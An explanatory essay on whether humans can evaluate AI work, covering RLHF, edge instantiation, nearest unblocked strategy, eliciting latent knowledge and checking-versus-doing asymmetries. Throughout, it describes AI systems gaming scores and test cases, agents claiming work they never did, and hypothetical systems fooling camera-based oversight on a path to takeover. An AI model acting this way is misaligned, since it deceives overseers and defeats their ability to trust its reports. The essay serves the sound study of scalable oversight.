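# AI work that human overseers cannot evaluate

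## Why does it matter whether people can evaluate AI work?

AI systems now write software, draft scientific papers, prove theorems and carry out long sequences of actions on computers. People judge this work at two stages. During training, their judgements shape what a system learns to produce. Later, someone has to decide whether to publish the paper, ship the code or act on the plan. A person who judges the work at either stage is called an overseer, or reviewer.

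An overseer who cannot tell good work from bad work that looks good is not much use. One long-running dispute about AI risk is over how often overseers will miss perverse outcomes, which are results that score well by the stated measure but that the people who set the measure would reject if they understood them. Some people expect reviewers to notice such outcomes early and train them away, while others doubt that reviewers will always recognise them.

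### How human judgement enters training

A large language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model many abilities but does little to make it use them as its developers would like, so they train it further. A central technique for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls RLHF the cornerstone of aligning recent models with human wishes. People rate the model's outputs or pick the better of two. Because training needs far more outputs than people can rate, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the first model in small steps so that its outputs earn higher predicted ratings.

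This procedure measures whether people approved of an output, or whether the reward model predicts they would, but it doesn't directly measure whether the output is good. Either measure can be misleading, and Ngo and colleagues cite an example of each. In a 2017 experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a system to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it looked like a grasp, and the human raters rewarded it. In the other example, language models learned to produce text that the reward model scored very highly but human raters thought was bad. Developers can catch the second kind of failure by going back to the raters, but they can't catch the first that way unless the raters also see the claw from another angle.

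Human judgement can also enter through an automatic score. A developer writes a rule that assigns reward based on, for example, the number of tests a program passes or the points in a game. The developer exercises judgement only when designing the rule, and any gap between the rule and what the developer wants remains until someone inspects the results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a recent example. The company gave nine copies of its model Claude a research problem with a single numerical score, which measured how close a strong model could come to its best possible performance when a much weaker model taught it. On mathematics tasks, one copy found that the most common answer tended to be right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model pick that answer every time. On a coding task, where the job was to predict whether code was correct, a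 copy ran the code against some tests and used the results. Anthropic's staff detected these entries and disqualified them.

The remaining route is review before use. Engineers read code before adding it to a product, editors send papers to referees, and firms try a system on minor jobs before trusting it with major ones. Such review affects the model indirectly, because developers usually respond to a bad result by changing the training.

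### Edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategy

People worried about perverse outcomes before language models existed. Two of the main ideas behind this worry come from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

Edge instantiation is the claim that the highest-scoring solution to a stated goal tends to lie at an extreme that the people who set the goal did not intend. Yudkowsky, in *Edge instantiation*, an entry he last edited in 2016, illustrates it with an early proposal by Bill Hibbard to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile and teach them the goal from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. Suppose the score counts smiling faces, whatever their size, and the system has a fixed quantity of matter *M*. If each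 face takes a quantity *s*, the count is *M*/*s*, which rises as *s* shrinks, until physics sets a limit. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values.

This claim is stronger than saying that instructions are ambiguous. If "smile" were merely ambiguous, a system might pick a strange reading by bad luck, but here it picks the strange reading because that reading is extreme. Yudkowsky presents this as a hypothesis about advanced systems and expects it to apply much less to weak ones. A weak system with the same goal might find no better way to produce smiles than to make people happy, and its developers would conclude that the goal was good.

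A companion claim, called nearest unblocked strategy, concerns repairs. When people forbid one bad solution, a strong optimiser moves to the most similar solution that they still allow. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical system whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, its best available plan is to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty for administering heroin, so the system turns to cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and it plans to research a new one. Further bans lead it to pay humans to administer the heroin, then to plan an advertising campaign persuading people to take it voluntarily. After one more ban, the system goes back to helping with the garbage and seems to behave well until it is capable enough to consider altering human brains directly.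 By then, the programmers can no longer edit its goal.

The system ranks plans by a score *U*₁, and its best reachable plan is *X*₁. The programmers add a term *P*₁ that is large and negative for the plans they have thought to forbid and zero for all others, so the new score is *U*₂ = *U*₁ + *P*₁. The ranking of the other plans doesn't change. Permitted plans similar to *X*₁ still benefit from whatever made *X*₁ score well, so the new best plan is likely to be one of them.

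The entry limits the claim to cases where the system is running a search that can find substitutes, there are too many options for anyone to list the plans similar to a bad one, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they want. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, since anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square can replace the centre. Chess fails the third because it defines a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning.

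In a comment below the entry, Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper to which Ngo and colleagues trace RLHF, objected that people will probably never build a system that maximises one thing minus a list of hand-written exceptions, because the design looks hopeless from the start. He thought the story was an argument against that design and showed little about AI in general. The entry's author replied that they might really disagree about whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a rich space of options. Christiano's point has force, since under RLHF the score comes from human ratings and nobody writes out the exceptions. But when a rater marks down a bad output and a developer retrains the system on that rating, they are doing something close to adding a penalty.

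### The argument that reviewers would notice

Molecular smiley faces and compulsory heroin are so vivid that nobody would mistake either for success, which weakens them as examples. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build a case on this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or attempt theft, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations routinely require a system to perform reliably in less critical settings before they trust it with consequential decisions, and that a system without common sense would fail those earlier tests.

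Their reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. Perverse outcomes are conspicuous. A result that meets the letter of a goal and defeats its purpose looks wrong to an ordinary observer.
2. Reviewers see them. People inspect what a system does in training and in low-stakes trials, before much depends on it.
3. Training removes them. Once people have seen a bad behaviour, developers penalise it or redesign the system, and the behaviour goes away.
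4. Perverse outcomes therefore do not survive into consequential use.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps, so an opponent has to deny one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a system might behave well during evaluation and badly afterwards, and that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard deception as an engineering problem and think advances in AI also help people detect it. They also expect that systems which pursue a single score over a long period will be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended real settings. One of their examples is a boat-racing program that circled the same targets for points and never headed for the finish.

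The score-gaming at Anthropic fits this picture well, since staff caught it and threw out the results. But it is limited evidence, because a developer can report only the tricks its reviewers found. A list of caught tricks will look like good oversight whether or not the reviewers missed others.

### Which premise the rejoinder attacks

The rejoinder disputes premise 1. A robot stealing paperclips looks wrong to anyone in the shop, but a faulty statistical analysis looks sound to most people and to many statisticians in a hurry. If perverse outcomes in some kind of work don't look wrong, inspection won't reveal them, so premise 2 also fails for that work.

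Premise 3 then becomes part of the problem. Suppose a system has ten ways of inflating its score, and reviewers can recognise eight of them. Retraining removes those eight. The other two still earn extra reward, and the next inspection finds nothing, just as it would if the system had no bad habits. Ngo and colleagues argue that when supervisors using RLHF penalise the misbehaviour they catch, they also teach the system which misbehaviour goes unnoticed, and it becomes hard to tell whether the system has improved or become subtler. This is the nearest unblocked strategy problem, except that what gets blocked is whatever reviewers can recognise rather than what is on a hand-written list. Ajeya Cotra goes further in Cold Takes' *Appendices*, where she expects that scaling up this style of training would eventually end in an AI takeover "even if we test for unintended behaviors and modify our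 training to eliminate them". The strength of her forecast depends on the case against premise 1.

Much depends on which work is hard to judge, and the dispute is mainly about four kinds: scientific results, complex software, economic strategies and long chains of actions. Ngo and colleagues offer hypothetical cases for the first three. A system rewarded for novel findings might falsify data or try different analyses until one looks significant. A system tasked with producing popular software might design an addictive interface, and one tasked with making money might manipulate a market by flooding it with orders. Long chains of actions are hard to judge because a reviewer may have thousands of steps to read. For all four kinds, a reviewer may lack the time or the concepts needed to judge the work.

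These hypothetical cases support the rejoinder less than they seem to. Falsified data and market manipulation are known kinds of misconduct because investigators have caught people at them. The cases show that bad work can get past busy reviewers for a while, which is enough to cast doubt on premise 2. To challenge the strongest form of premise 1, the rejoinder needs cases of work whose faults reviewers have no means of recognising. Anthropic calls this possibility "alien science", meaning research by AI systems whose ideas people can no longer verify, but adds that for now its staff can still interpret what the systems did and why.

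### Where AI stands against its reviewers in 2026

AI systems are already better than most human reviewers at some kinds of work and well short of experts at others. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of 124 scholarly papers with reviews by well-paid experts and found that the AI reviews had about a third the experts' rate of incorrect claims. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, an AI judge preferred the AI review in every pair, and three former journal editors preferred it 87 percent of the time, though they judged only ten pairs. In a medical preprint reported in GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the best model found 96 percent of the errors that researchers had planted in papers. Human reviewers in 2008 found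 27 percent, but nobody had told them to list every error, and many may have stopped at the first serious one. In mathematics, Anthropic has announced that Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI agents have done worse at original research. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 15 papers each on open problems set by scientists, nearly all of them from US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), an analysis of the same papers, finds that the failures cluster where the write-up departs from the work. The paper did not match the code in 52 percent of the relevant checks, while hard-coded values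 turned up in 1 percent. The grader was an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, which also wrote 15 of the papers and came out best on integrity, so the ranking of the agents deserves some caution. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* quotes an international safety report as saying that leading systems may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. The term also covers proposed methods for solving this problem, many of which use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems.

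## What does it mean that work cannot be evaluated even in principle?

People who say that nobody can evaluate a piece of work may mean different things. The reviewer may have an hour for a job that needs a month, may not understand an idea the work depends on, or may have no access to a fact needed to judge it. People may also disagree about what counts as good work of that kind. These difficulties have different remedies, so a useful test is whether more time, more reviewers or some teaching would remove the difficulty.

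### Telling the barriers apart

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical security camera with a hundred software weaknesses, each of which a person could think of if they went looking. Someone attacks the camera through one of them. An observer who studies the attacker's actions thinks of three other weaknesses, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. The observer could have caught the attack by checking all hundred weaknesses or by splitting the list among ten colleagues. This is a time barrier, meaning that a reviewer could judge the work, but only with more hours or helpers than they have.

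Now suppose the attack exploits a fact about transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless, and that no human has yet discovered the physics behind it. The observer and a thousand colleagues with the same education could study the actions for a year and find nothing. This is a conceptual barrier, where a reviewer lacks ideas or facts needed to judge the work, so spending more time on the work alone doesn't help. Teaching would remove the barrier, but if only the AI system has the knowledge, the reviewer has to learn from the system under review. This may still work, because the reviewer can test claims about transistors by experiment, and researchers have had some success in teaching chess grandmasters concepts taken from a machine.

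Colleagues can supply the time or knowledge that an evaluator lacks. A biologist who can't judge the statistics in a paper faces a conceptual barrier, but the biologist's employer may only need to call a statistician. The phrase "even in principle" applies only when no one available has the concepts needed to judge the work.

Some difficulties remain after all three remedies. A referee who has only the text of a paper can't tell whether its experiments took place, however much time or knowledge the referee has. The AI agents that Lee, Kim and colleagues tested often claimed to have done work they hadn't, and a referee needs access to the agents' records to discover this.

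The remaining difficulty is the lack of an agreed standard. Suppose a plan would close a small rural hospital and spend the savings on ambulances. Two reviewers might accept every forecast in the plan and still disagree about whether it is good. A task without clear criteria for success is called a fuzzy task. The problem is a missing standard rather than hidden facts if the reviewers would still disagree after seeing all the evidence. They would then have to decide what they want before anyone could say whether the plan achieves it.

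### The air conditioner

The best-known illustration of a conceptual barrier in this debate is the Arbital article *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015). It calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or predict precisely what it can and can't do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. This unpredictability needn't prevent evaluation, because a novice who can't predict the program's moves can still see who won.

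Strong cognitive uncontainability further requires that the agent know facts people don't, and be able to use them to form strategies that people wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. A companion entry, *Strong uncontainability*, gives the example of someone from the tenth century guessing how a person in the twentieth might cool a house. They could suggest sensible ideas, such as building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room, but not air conditioning. Even with an exact blueprint, they wouldn't expect the machine to work, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

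The definition can be put in terms of probability. Let *K* be what the observer already knows and *F* the missing background facts. For a strongly uncontainable strategy *s*, the observer who has seen *s* in full still gives it a poor chance:

P(*s* works | *K*) is low, while P(*s* works | *K*, *F*) is high.

The observer's estimate rises once someone supplies *F*, so teaching removes this barrier. The entry leaves open whether there are useful domains that people cannot understand even after an explanation, just as a chimpanzee presumably cannot understand an air conditioner.

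How common such strategies are depends on the domain. Nobody can be strongly uncontainable at tic-tac-toe. We understand chemistry well enough to know that no chemist, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. We understand human psychology much less well, and people have often been surprised by the ways others found to exploit it. *Strong uncontainability* also gives a historical example: people in the tenth century had the same kind of brain as people in the twentieth, but couldn't have judged most of the best modern solutions to their problems. This is good evidence that intelligent reviewers can lack the concepts they need. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the gap took a thousand years and a great many people to open, and the example doesn't show how quickly an AI system could open a similar one.

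### The cold air and the ozone layer

Both entries concern what an observer could recognise in advance. Yudkowsky grants that an explanation, or seeing the machine run, might convince the medieval observer. If that observer had a working air conditioner, they could feel the cold air and notice the room becoming comfortable. This would be an outcome test, which means judging work by an observable result without following how it came about. On the narrow question of whether the machine cools a room, their verdict would be as good as an engineer's.

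The machine contains a refrigerant, a fluid that absorbs heat indoors as it evaporates and releases it outdoors as it condenses. For much of the twentieth century, many refrigerants were chlorine compounds. They hardly burn, and a small leak does no obvious harm to anyone in the house. But the leaked gas slowly rises to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks it apart and the freed chlorine destroys ozone. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so with less ozone, more of that light reaches people on the ground.

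The person enjoying the cold air can't observe the damage, because it happens many kilometres overhead and years later. Even if they could, they wouldn't know what to look for, because they have no concept of ozone or ultraviolet light. Running the machine for another summer would only show them that it cools the air.

In *Interrogative Closure*, the philosopher Colin McGinn discusses minds that can't properly frame the question they need to ask. He argues that people in this position won't know it and will suppose they are more or less on the right track, and he compares them to children who ask why Tuesday doesn't follow Sunday. McGinn is writing about the relation between mind and brain, but his description also fits the owner of the air conditioner, who has a clear question about cooling and a satisfactory answer to it.

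The engineers who introduced these refrigerants were in much the same position. They wanted something safer than the toxic and flammable fluids then in use, and they found it. The new refrigerants passed every test their reviewers thought to run, and about four decades went by before chemists recognised the threat to the ozone layer. Governments then restricted them. The example shows that work can pass review and still cause harm without any AI or any intent to deceive, and that people can eventually find the fault and act on it.

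### Inaccessible information

The owner of the air conditioner has nobody to ask, but an overseer of an AI system may be better off, because the system may contain the information the overseer lacks. Paul Christiano's 2020 idea of "inaccessible information" concerns whether people can get that information out.

Christiano counts information as accessible if people can check it directly, given other things they can check. He also counts it as accessible if the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right would get it right too, as when a system trained to predict tomorrow also predicts next month. Everything else is inaccessible. People can check what a bank statement shows more easily than whether the money is really under their control, and whether an argument convinces them more easily than whether it is correct.

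A system may build up information that people can't check because it helps the system predict things they can check. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives the example of a world where people have invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. They record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days and train a neural network on the records, which then accurately predicts the positions many days ahead. Astronomers could test every forecast against the sky, but if the network had come to use something like the law of gravity, they would have no direct way to read the law out of it.

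For planets, people may need only the forecasts. Christiano worries about cases where people care about the unseen facts themselves, or lose out by ignoring them. He imagines a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. Those figures would look fine for a while, even as the company used up its customers' goodwill and let its code become impossible to maintain. This starts as a hidden-fact problem, but it can become a conceptual one if the system's information doesn't correspond to any idea that people have.

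### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in 2021, turns this worry into a precise problem. In its example, an AI system operates the defences of a vault that holds a diamond, because the vault's owners can't work out how to use them all. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the video so far from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good. The system searches for actions whose predicted video people would approve, and carries them out.

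Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, but a video of a diamond on its pedestal is easy to judge. The search ranks plans by the video. A plan that stops a thief produces a good video, but so does a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they don't want to rely on it, because a capable enough system might defeat those too and because they would rather not have a system searching for ways to fool its owners at all.

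The owners have the concepts to understand that the diamond is gone, but they don't know that it is. The predictor must represent that fact somehow, or it couldn't forecast what a tampered camera will show. The owners would like to add a reporter, an extra component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truthful "no" would be enough for them to reject the plan, even if they didn't understand how the tampering worked.

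The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases, where a weak system runs the vault and people are sure what happened. But two very different reporters would do equally well in that training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of the situation into human terms and answers from that.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

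Let *z* be the predictor's internal state and *v* the video and actions that a person sees. The translator's answer is *T*(*z*) and the simulator's is *H*(*v*). The training examples are easy cases that people judge correctly, so *T*(*z*) = *H*(*v*) for all of them, and the two reporters have the same loss (the error that training reduces). If someone has tampered with the camera in a way no person could detect, *T*(*z*) is "no" and *H*(*v*) is "yes". If the people labelling the easy cases sometimes make mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

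Christiano and colleagues look for training examples that would separate an honest reporter from one that imitates a human observer. They first propose having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then record what really happened. A reporter that imitates a casual observer would give wrong answers on these examples. One that imitates an observer who patiently checks all hundred weaknesses in the camera would answer correctly. It would still miss the attack based on unknown transistor physics, because extra diligence removes the time barrier but not the conceptual one.

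So they next suppose that AI assistants help people learn new science, which the operator can use to create harder examples. The obstacle is that training a network to make predictions may take much less computation than working out an explanation that people can understand. In their example, a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation to train than a model that could explain why a given protein folds as it does. The bad reporter could then imitate a human who has been taught as much as the available computation allows.

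The last proposal along these lines from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is for people to adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, whether or not science would have led them to it. In the worst case, that model has no part corresponding to "diamond" or "robber", and people who adopted it would no longer know how to ask their question. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced this work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

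The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also invited proposals from others, and *ELK prize results* discusses one that rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. This is meant to give a low score to a human simulator, which ignores most of that state. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers vary with the state as required, but they are no more truthful.

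All these counterexamples are worst cases. ARC's method discards a proposal as soon as someone describes a plausible way for it to fail, without estimating how likely the failure is. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would produce, and they find it plausible at first sight that translating the predictor's picture is the most natural way to answer. The vault example therefore shows that an AI system could correctly answer every question people can check and still answer the rest falsely, but not that AI systems will tell people what they expect to hear. The possibility extends to questions as plain as where a diamond is, since ARC deliberately leaves borderline and confusing questions aside.

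### Is anything closed to people for good?

Every barrier so far, except the lack of a standard, could be overcome, at least in theory, with more time, teaching or better access to the facts. On the strongest reading, "cannot evaluate even in principle" means that people could not evaluate some work whatever help they had.

McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), argues that such limits are possible. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, but electrons are still real. He also imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could never conceive of atoms or explain anything that depends on them, though it might notice that there was something to explain. Human minds are also built in a particular way,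 and McGinn sees no reason to assume that they can solve every problem. He thinks people can't work out how brains produce consciousness.

It is easier to accept that such limits may exist than to say where they are. McGinn notes that the philosopher John Locke thought the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and that Locke now appears to have been wrong. McGinn concedes that long failure to solve a problem is suggestive but hardly conclusive evidence of a limit.

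The physicist David Deutsch rejects the possibility of work that humans cannot evaluate even in principle. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reports his argument, from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, that humans can explain anything that can be explained. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if the limit is speed or memory, people can overcome it with computers, just as they have long used pencil and paper.

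But someone can carry out a calculation without understanding it. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* also includes the objection that a kindergartner could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic and so perform any computation one step at a time. He would have no idea why he was doing it or how it related to anything else. If he forgot part of it, he couldn't work it out again and might not notice the loss.

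In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry reply to McGinn with a similar distinction, between being able to represent the correct answer to a question and being able to grasp it psychologically. They argue that McGinn conflates the two by calling both "understanding", and that people might be able to represent a correct answer that they could never grasp.

This would help an overseer with some tasks more than others. Someone who can represent a long argument without grasping it may still be able to confirm, with a computer's help, that each step follows the rules. The child doing Boolean logic could do that much, but he couldn't judge whether the result was worth having or whether it would have an effect that people would object to, which is what makes an outcome perverse.

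### How strong a claim the risk argument needs

Even if Deutsch is right, an overseer may be unable to evaluate a piece of work in the time available, because his claim doesn't limit how long understanding might take. Chemists worked out what refrigerants do to ozone, as he would expect, but only after people had been releasing them for decades. If reviewers approve a perverse outcome in training this week, the system learns from their approval regardless of whether they would have seen the problem after another day's work, after ten years of research or never.

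The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doesn't require cognitive closure. It only requires a barrier that lasts as long as the time available, which could be a lack of hours or of concepts. This makes the argument much easier to support, since everyone agrees that reviewers run out of time.

It also makes the argument easier to answer. Unlike permanent closure, a temporary barrier can be dealt with by hiring more reviewers, taking longer, or declining to use work people don't understand. Someone who relies on temporary barriers has to explain why people won't do these things. Christiano and colleagues point to competition. They expect strong incentives to build systems that choose incomprehensible plans if those systems prove very effective, and they think someone may deploy them despite a significant risk. For the same reason, they want a solution that adds only a little to the cost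 of training. Facts about human understanding won't settle whether developers would refuse to pay more, because that depends on how firms and governments behave.

The risk argument also depends on reviewers approving the bad work. A person from the tenth century who saw only the blueprint would probably throw it away, and would lose only the chance of a cool house. But the owner who feels the cold air would order another machine. The vault's owners are in the same position when they see a diamond on the screen. In both cases the work has passed a test that the reviewer has good reason to trust, but its fault is in something the test doesn't measure.

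## Is checking work easier than doing it?

Jan Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), a talk he gave while leading alignment research at OpenAI, he gives the examples of spectators who can't play a sport but can tell who is winning, and people who could never build a smartphone but can work out which one they prefer. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he counts this principle among his five reasons for optimism and applies it to alignment research. If he is right, an overseer needn't be as capable as the system they oversee.

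Leike allows for exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. He also doubts that anyone has a good way of recognising good economic policy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he claimed only that checking is easier than doing "for a lot of tasks that we care about". He does not expect people to keep up with the checking unaided, so he wants other AI systems to help, for example by pointing out possible bugs for a person to confirm.

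Even when checking work is easier than doing it, an overseer may not have enough time to check. Suppose an engineer would need 1,000 hours to write a program and 100 to check it properly. Checking takes a tenth of the time, but an engineer with only ten hours still can't do it. If an AI system writes the program in an afternoon, the human check takes far longer than the writing.

### Verifier's law

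In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He calls a task verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. One task that meets these conditions is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Google's AlphaEvolve works on such problems by proposing solutions, scoring them and trying again.

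Preparation can make work easier to check. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a mathematics contest, and a good set of tests saves a programmer from reading every line. But Wei also lists tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people.

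Wei's evidence for the law is that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of those benchmarks are easy to check. But he notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. The benchmarks therefore include few tasks that could have counted against his law.

The law is partly good news for overseers, because it predicts that AI will improve fastest at work people can check. But training also rewards tricks that pass the check without doing the work. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early model trained with heavy reinforcement learning, "loves hacking test cases".

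### What P ≠ NP would show

Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea that checking is easier. It concerns families of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does this partly filled sudoku grid have a solution?" for grids of every size. A family belongs to the class NP if every question whose answer is yes has a short proof of that answer, called a certificate, that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For sudoku, the certificate is a completed grid. On an ordinary 9-by-9 puzzle, a reviewer compares the grid with the printed clues and looks for repeated digits in the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

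Factoring a number is also harder than checking its factors. Finding out by hand whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 89 takes some searching, but someone who is told that it equals 83 times 97 can confirm this by multiplying. Multiplication is still quick when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, but nobody knows a fast way to factor numbers of that size on an ordinary computer.

The class P contains the families of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some families of questions have answers that a computer can check quickly but that no method can find quickly in every case.

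Even a proof that P ≠ NP would show little about checking in general, because NP contains only questions whose "yes" answers are quick to check. It wouldn't settle whether factoring is hard, since factoring might still be in P. The "no" answers to questions in NP may not be quick to check. A completed grid shows that a sudoku has a solution, but for very large grids nobody knows a comparably short way to prove that there is no second solution.

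Complexity theory applies only once someone has specified a question exactly, and most work that people review is never specified that way. Someone buying a fridge, for example, wants the one that best suits their long-term preferences, but they can't write down a test for that, even one that would take a computer a billion years to run.

### A program that halts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a simple example in which checking work is harder than doing it. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and ends will do. But no algorithm can check, for every possible program, whether it halts.

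The impossibility proof goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose a checker *H* always correctly reported whether a program halts on a given input. Someone could then write a program *D* that reads the text of any program *p* and uses *H* to check whether *p* halts when given its own text. *D* then runs for ever if *H* reports that *p* halts, and halts if *H* reports that *p* runs for ever. When *D* is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever *H* reports about it. *H* is therefore wrong about *D*, so no such checker can exist.

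Commenters objected that Wentworth had compared unequal tasks, since the writer picks one convenient program while the checker must handle every program anyone might write. Checking the "hello" program is also easy, because a program with no loops and no calls to itself must stop.

Much of the difficulty also disappears if the writer has to supply evidence. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but checking that a given number is the product of exactly two primes seems to require factoring it. But the writer knows the primes, and a reviewer who is given them can check the claim quickly. Similarly, a programmer could supply a computer-checkable proof that their program halts.

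### Sending the work back

A reviewer can also reject any work they can't verify. One commenter compared Wentworth's task to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A customer who gets a pile of 6.0000001 inches can ask for more sand instead of finding a better ruler. Likewise, someone who orders a program that halts might receive one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. They can ask for another program without settling whether arithmetic is consistent.

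Many websites avoid a difficult check by restricting what users can submit. It is hard to check that an arbitrary piece of HTML, the code that defines a web page, is harmless, so these sites don't accept it. They offer a simpler format that allows bold text and links but leaves out most of what an attacker could use. This also limits what users can do with their posts.

The main problem with rejecting AI work that reviewers can't evaluate is that some of it is good. Suppose a system produces 100 designs, and reviewers approve 50, find faults in 20 and can't decide about 30. If 25 of the undecided designs are sound, rejecting all 30 avoids five bad designs but loses 25 good ones. The best designs may be among them. A medieval observer, for example, might reject the blueprint for an air conditioner because he couldn't tell that it would work. A firm that rejects all undecided work may also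 lose business to one that doesn't.

The policy also doesn't help with faults in the 50 designs that reviewers approved. A subtly broken program can look obviously correct, which gives the reviewer no reason to send it back. In training, rejecting unclear work rewards a system for producing work that seems clear. The system might learn to make its work simpler, which would be useful, or to leave out anything that would make the reviewer hesitate.

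### Finding a fault and ruling faults out

A reviewer can show that a program has a bug by finding one input that makes it fail. To show that it has no bugs, the reviewer must establish that it works correctly on every input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. The reviewer therefore needs an argument that covers all the inputs at once, or has to accept some risk of missing a bug.

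It is usually easier to confirm that work has good features than that it has no flaws. Wei observes that any layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram is working. They can see that photographs load and comments appear, but they won't learn from using the site whether a stranger could read their private messages.

Wentworth and one of his commenters disagreed about how much this matters. The commenter said that it is hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but fairly easy to confirm the problem once someone points it out, which AI systems could do. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that stays hard to recognise after it has been pointed out. He had found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks in the Underhanded C Contest, where people write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, once the tricks were explained. Wentworth answered that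 people mostly wouldn't notice the examples he had in mind, so the lack of known examples is very weak evidence that none exist. The commenter replied that people can look for flaws that take one hour to recognise, then ten, then a hundred, and that anyone who claims to have found a vulnerability can demonstrate it by attacking the system.

That is a good answer for faults somebody finds, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide when to stop looking. If an AI assistant reports no more bugs, there may be none left, or it may be unable to find the rest. Cryptographers have the same problem with AES, a widely used encryption standard. They have tried to break it for more than two decades without practical success, but nobody has proved it secure. Another commenter guessed that designing AES took about a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher.

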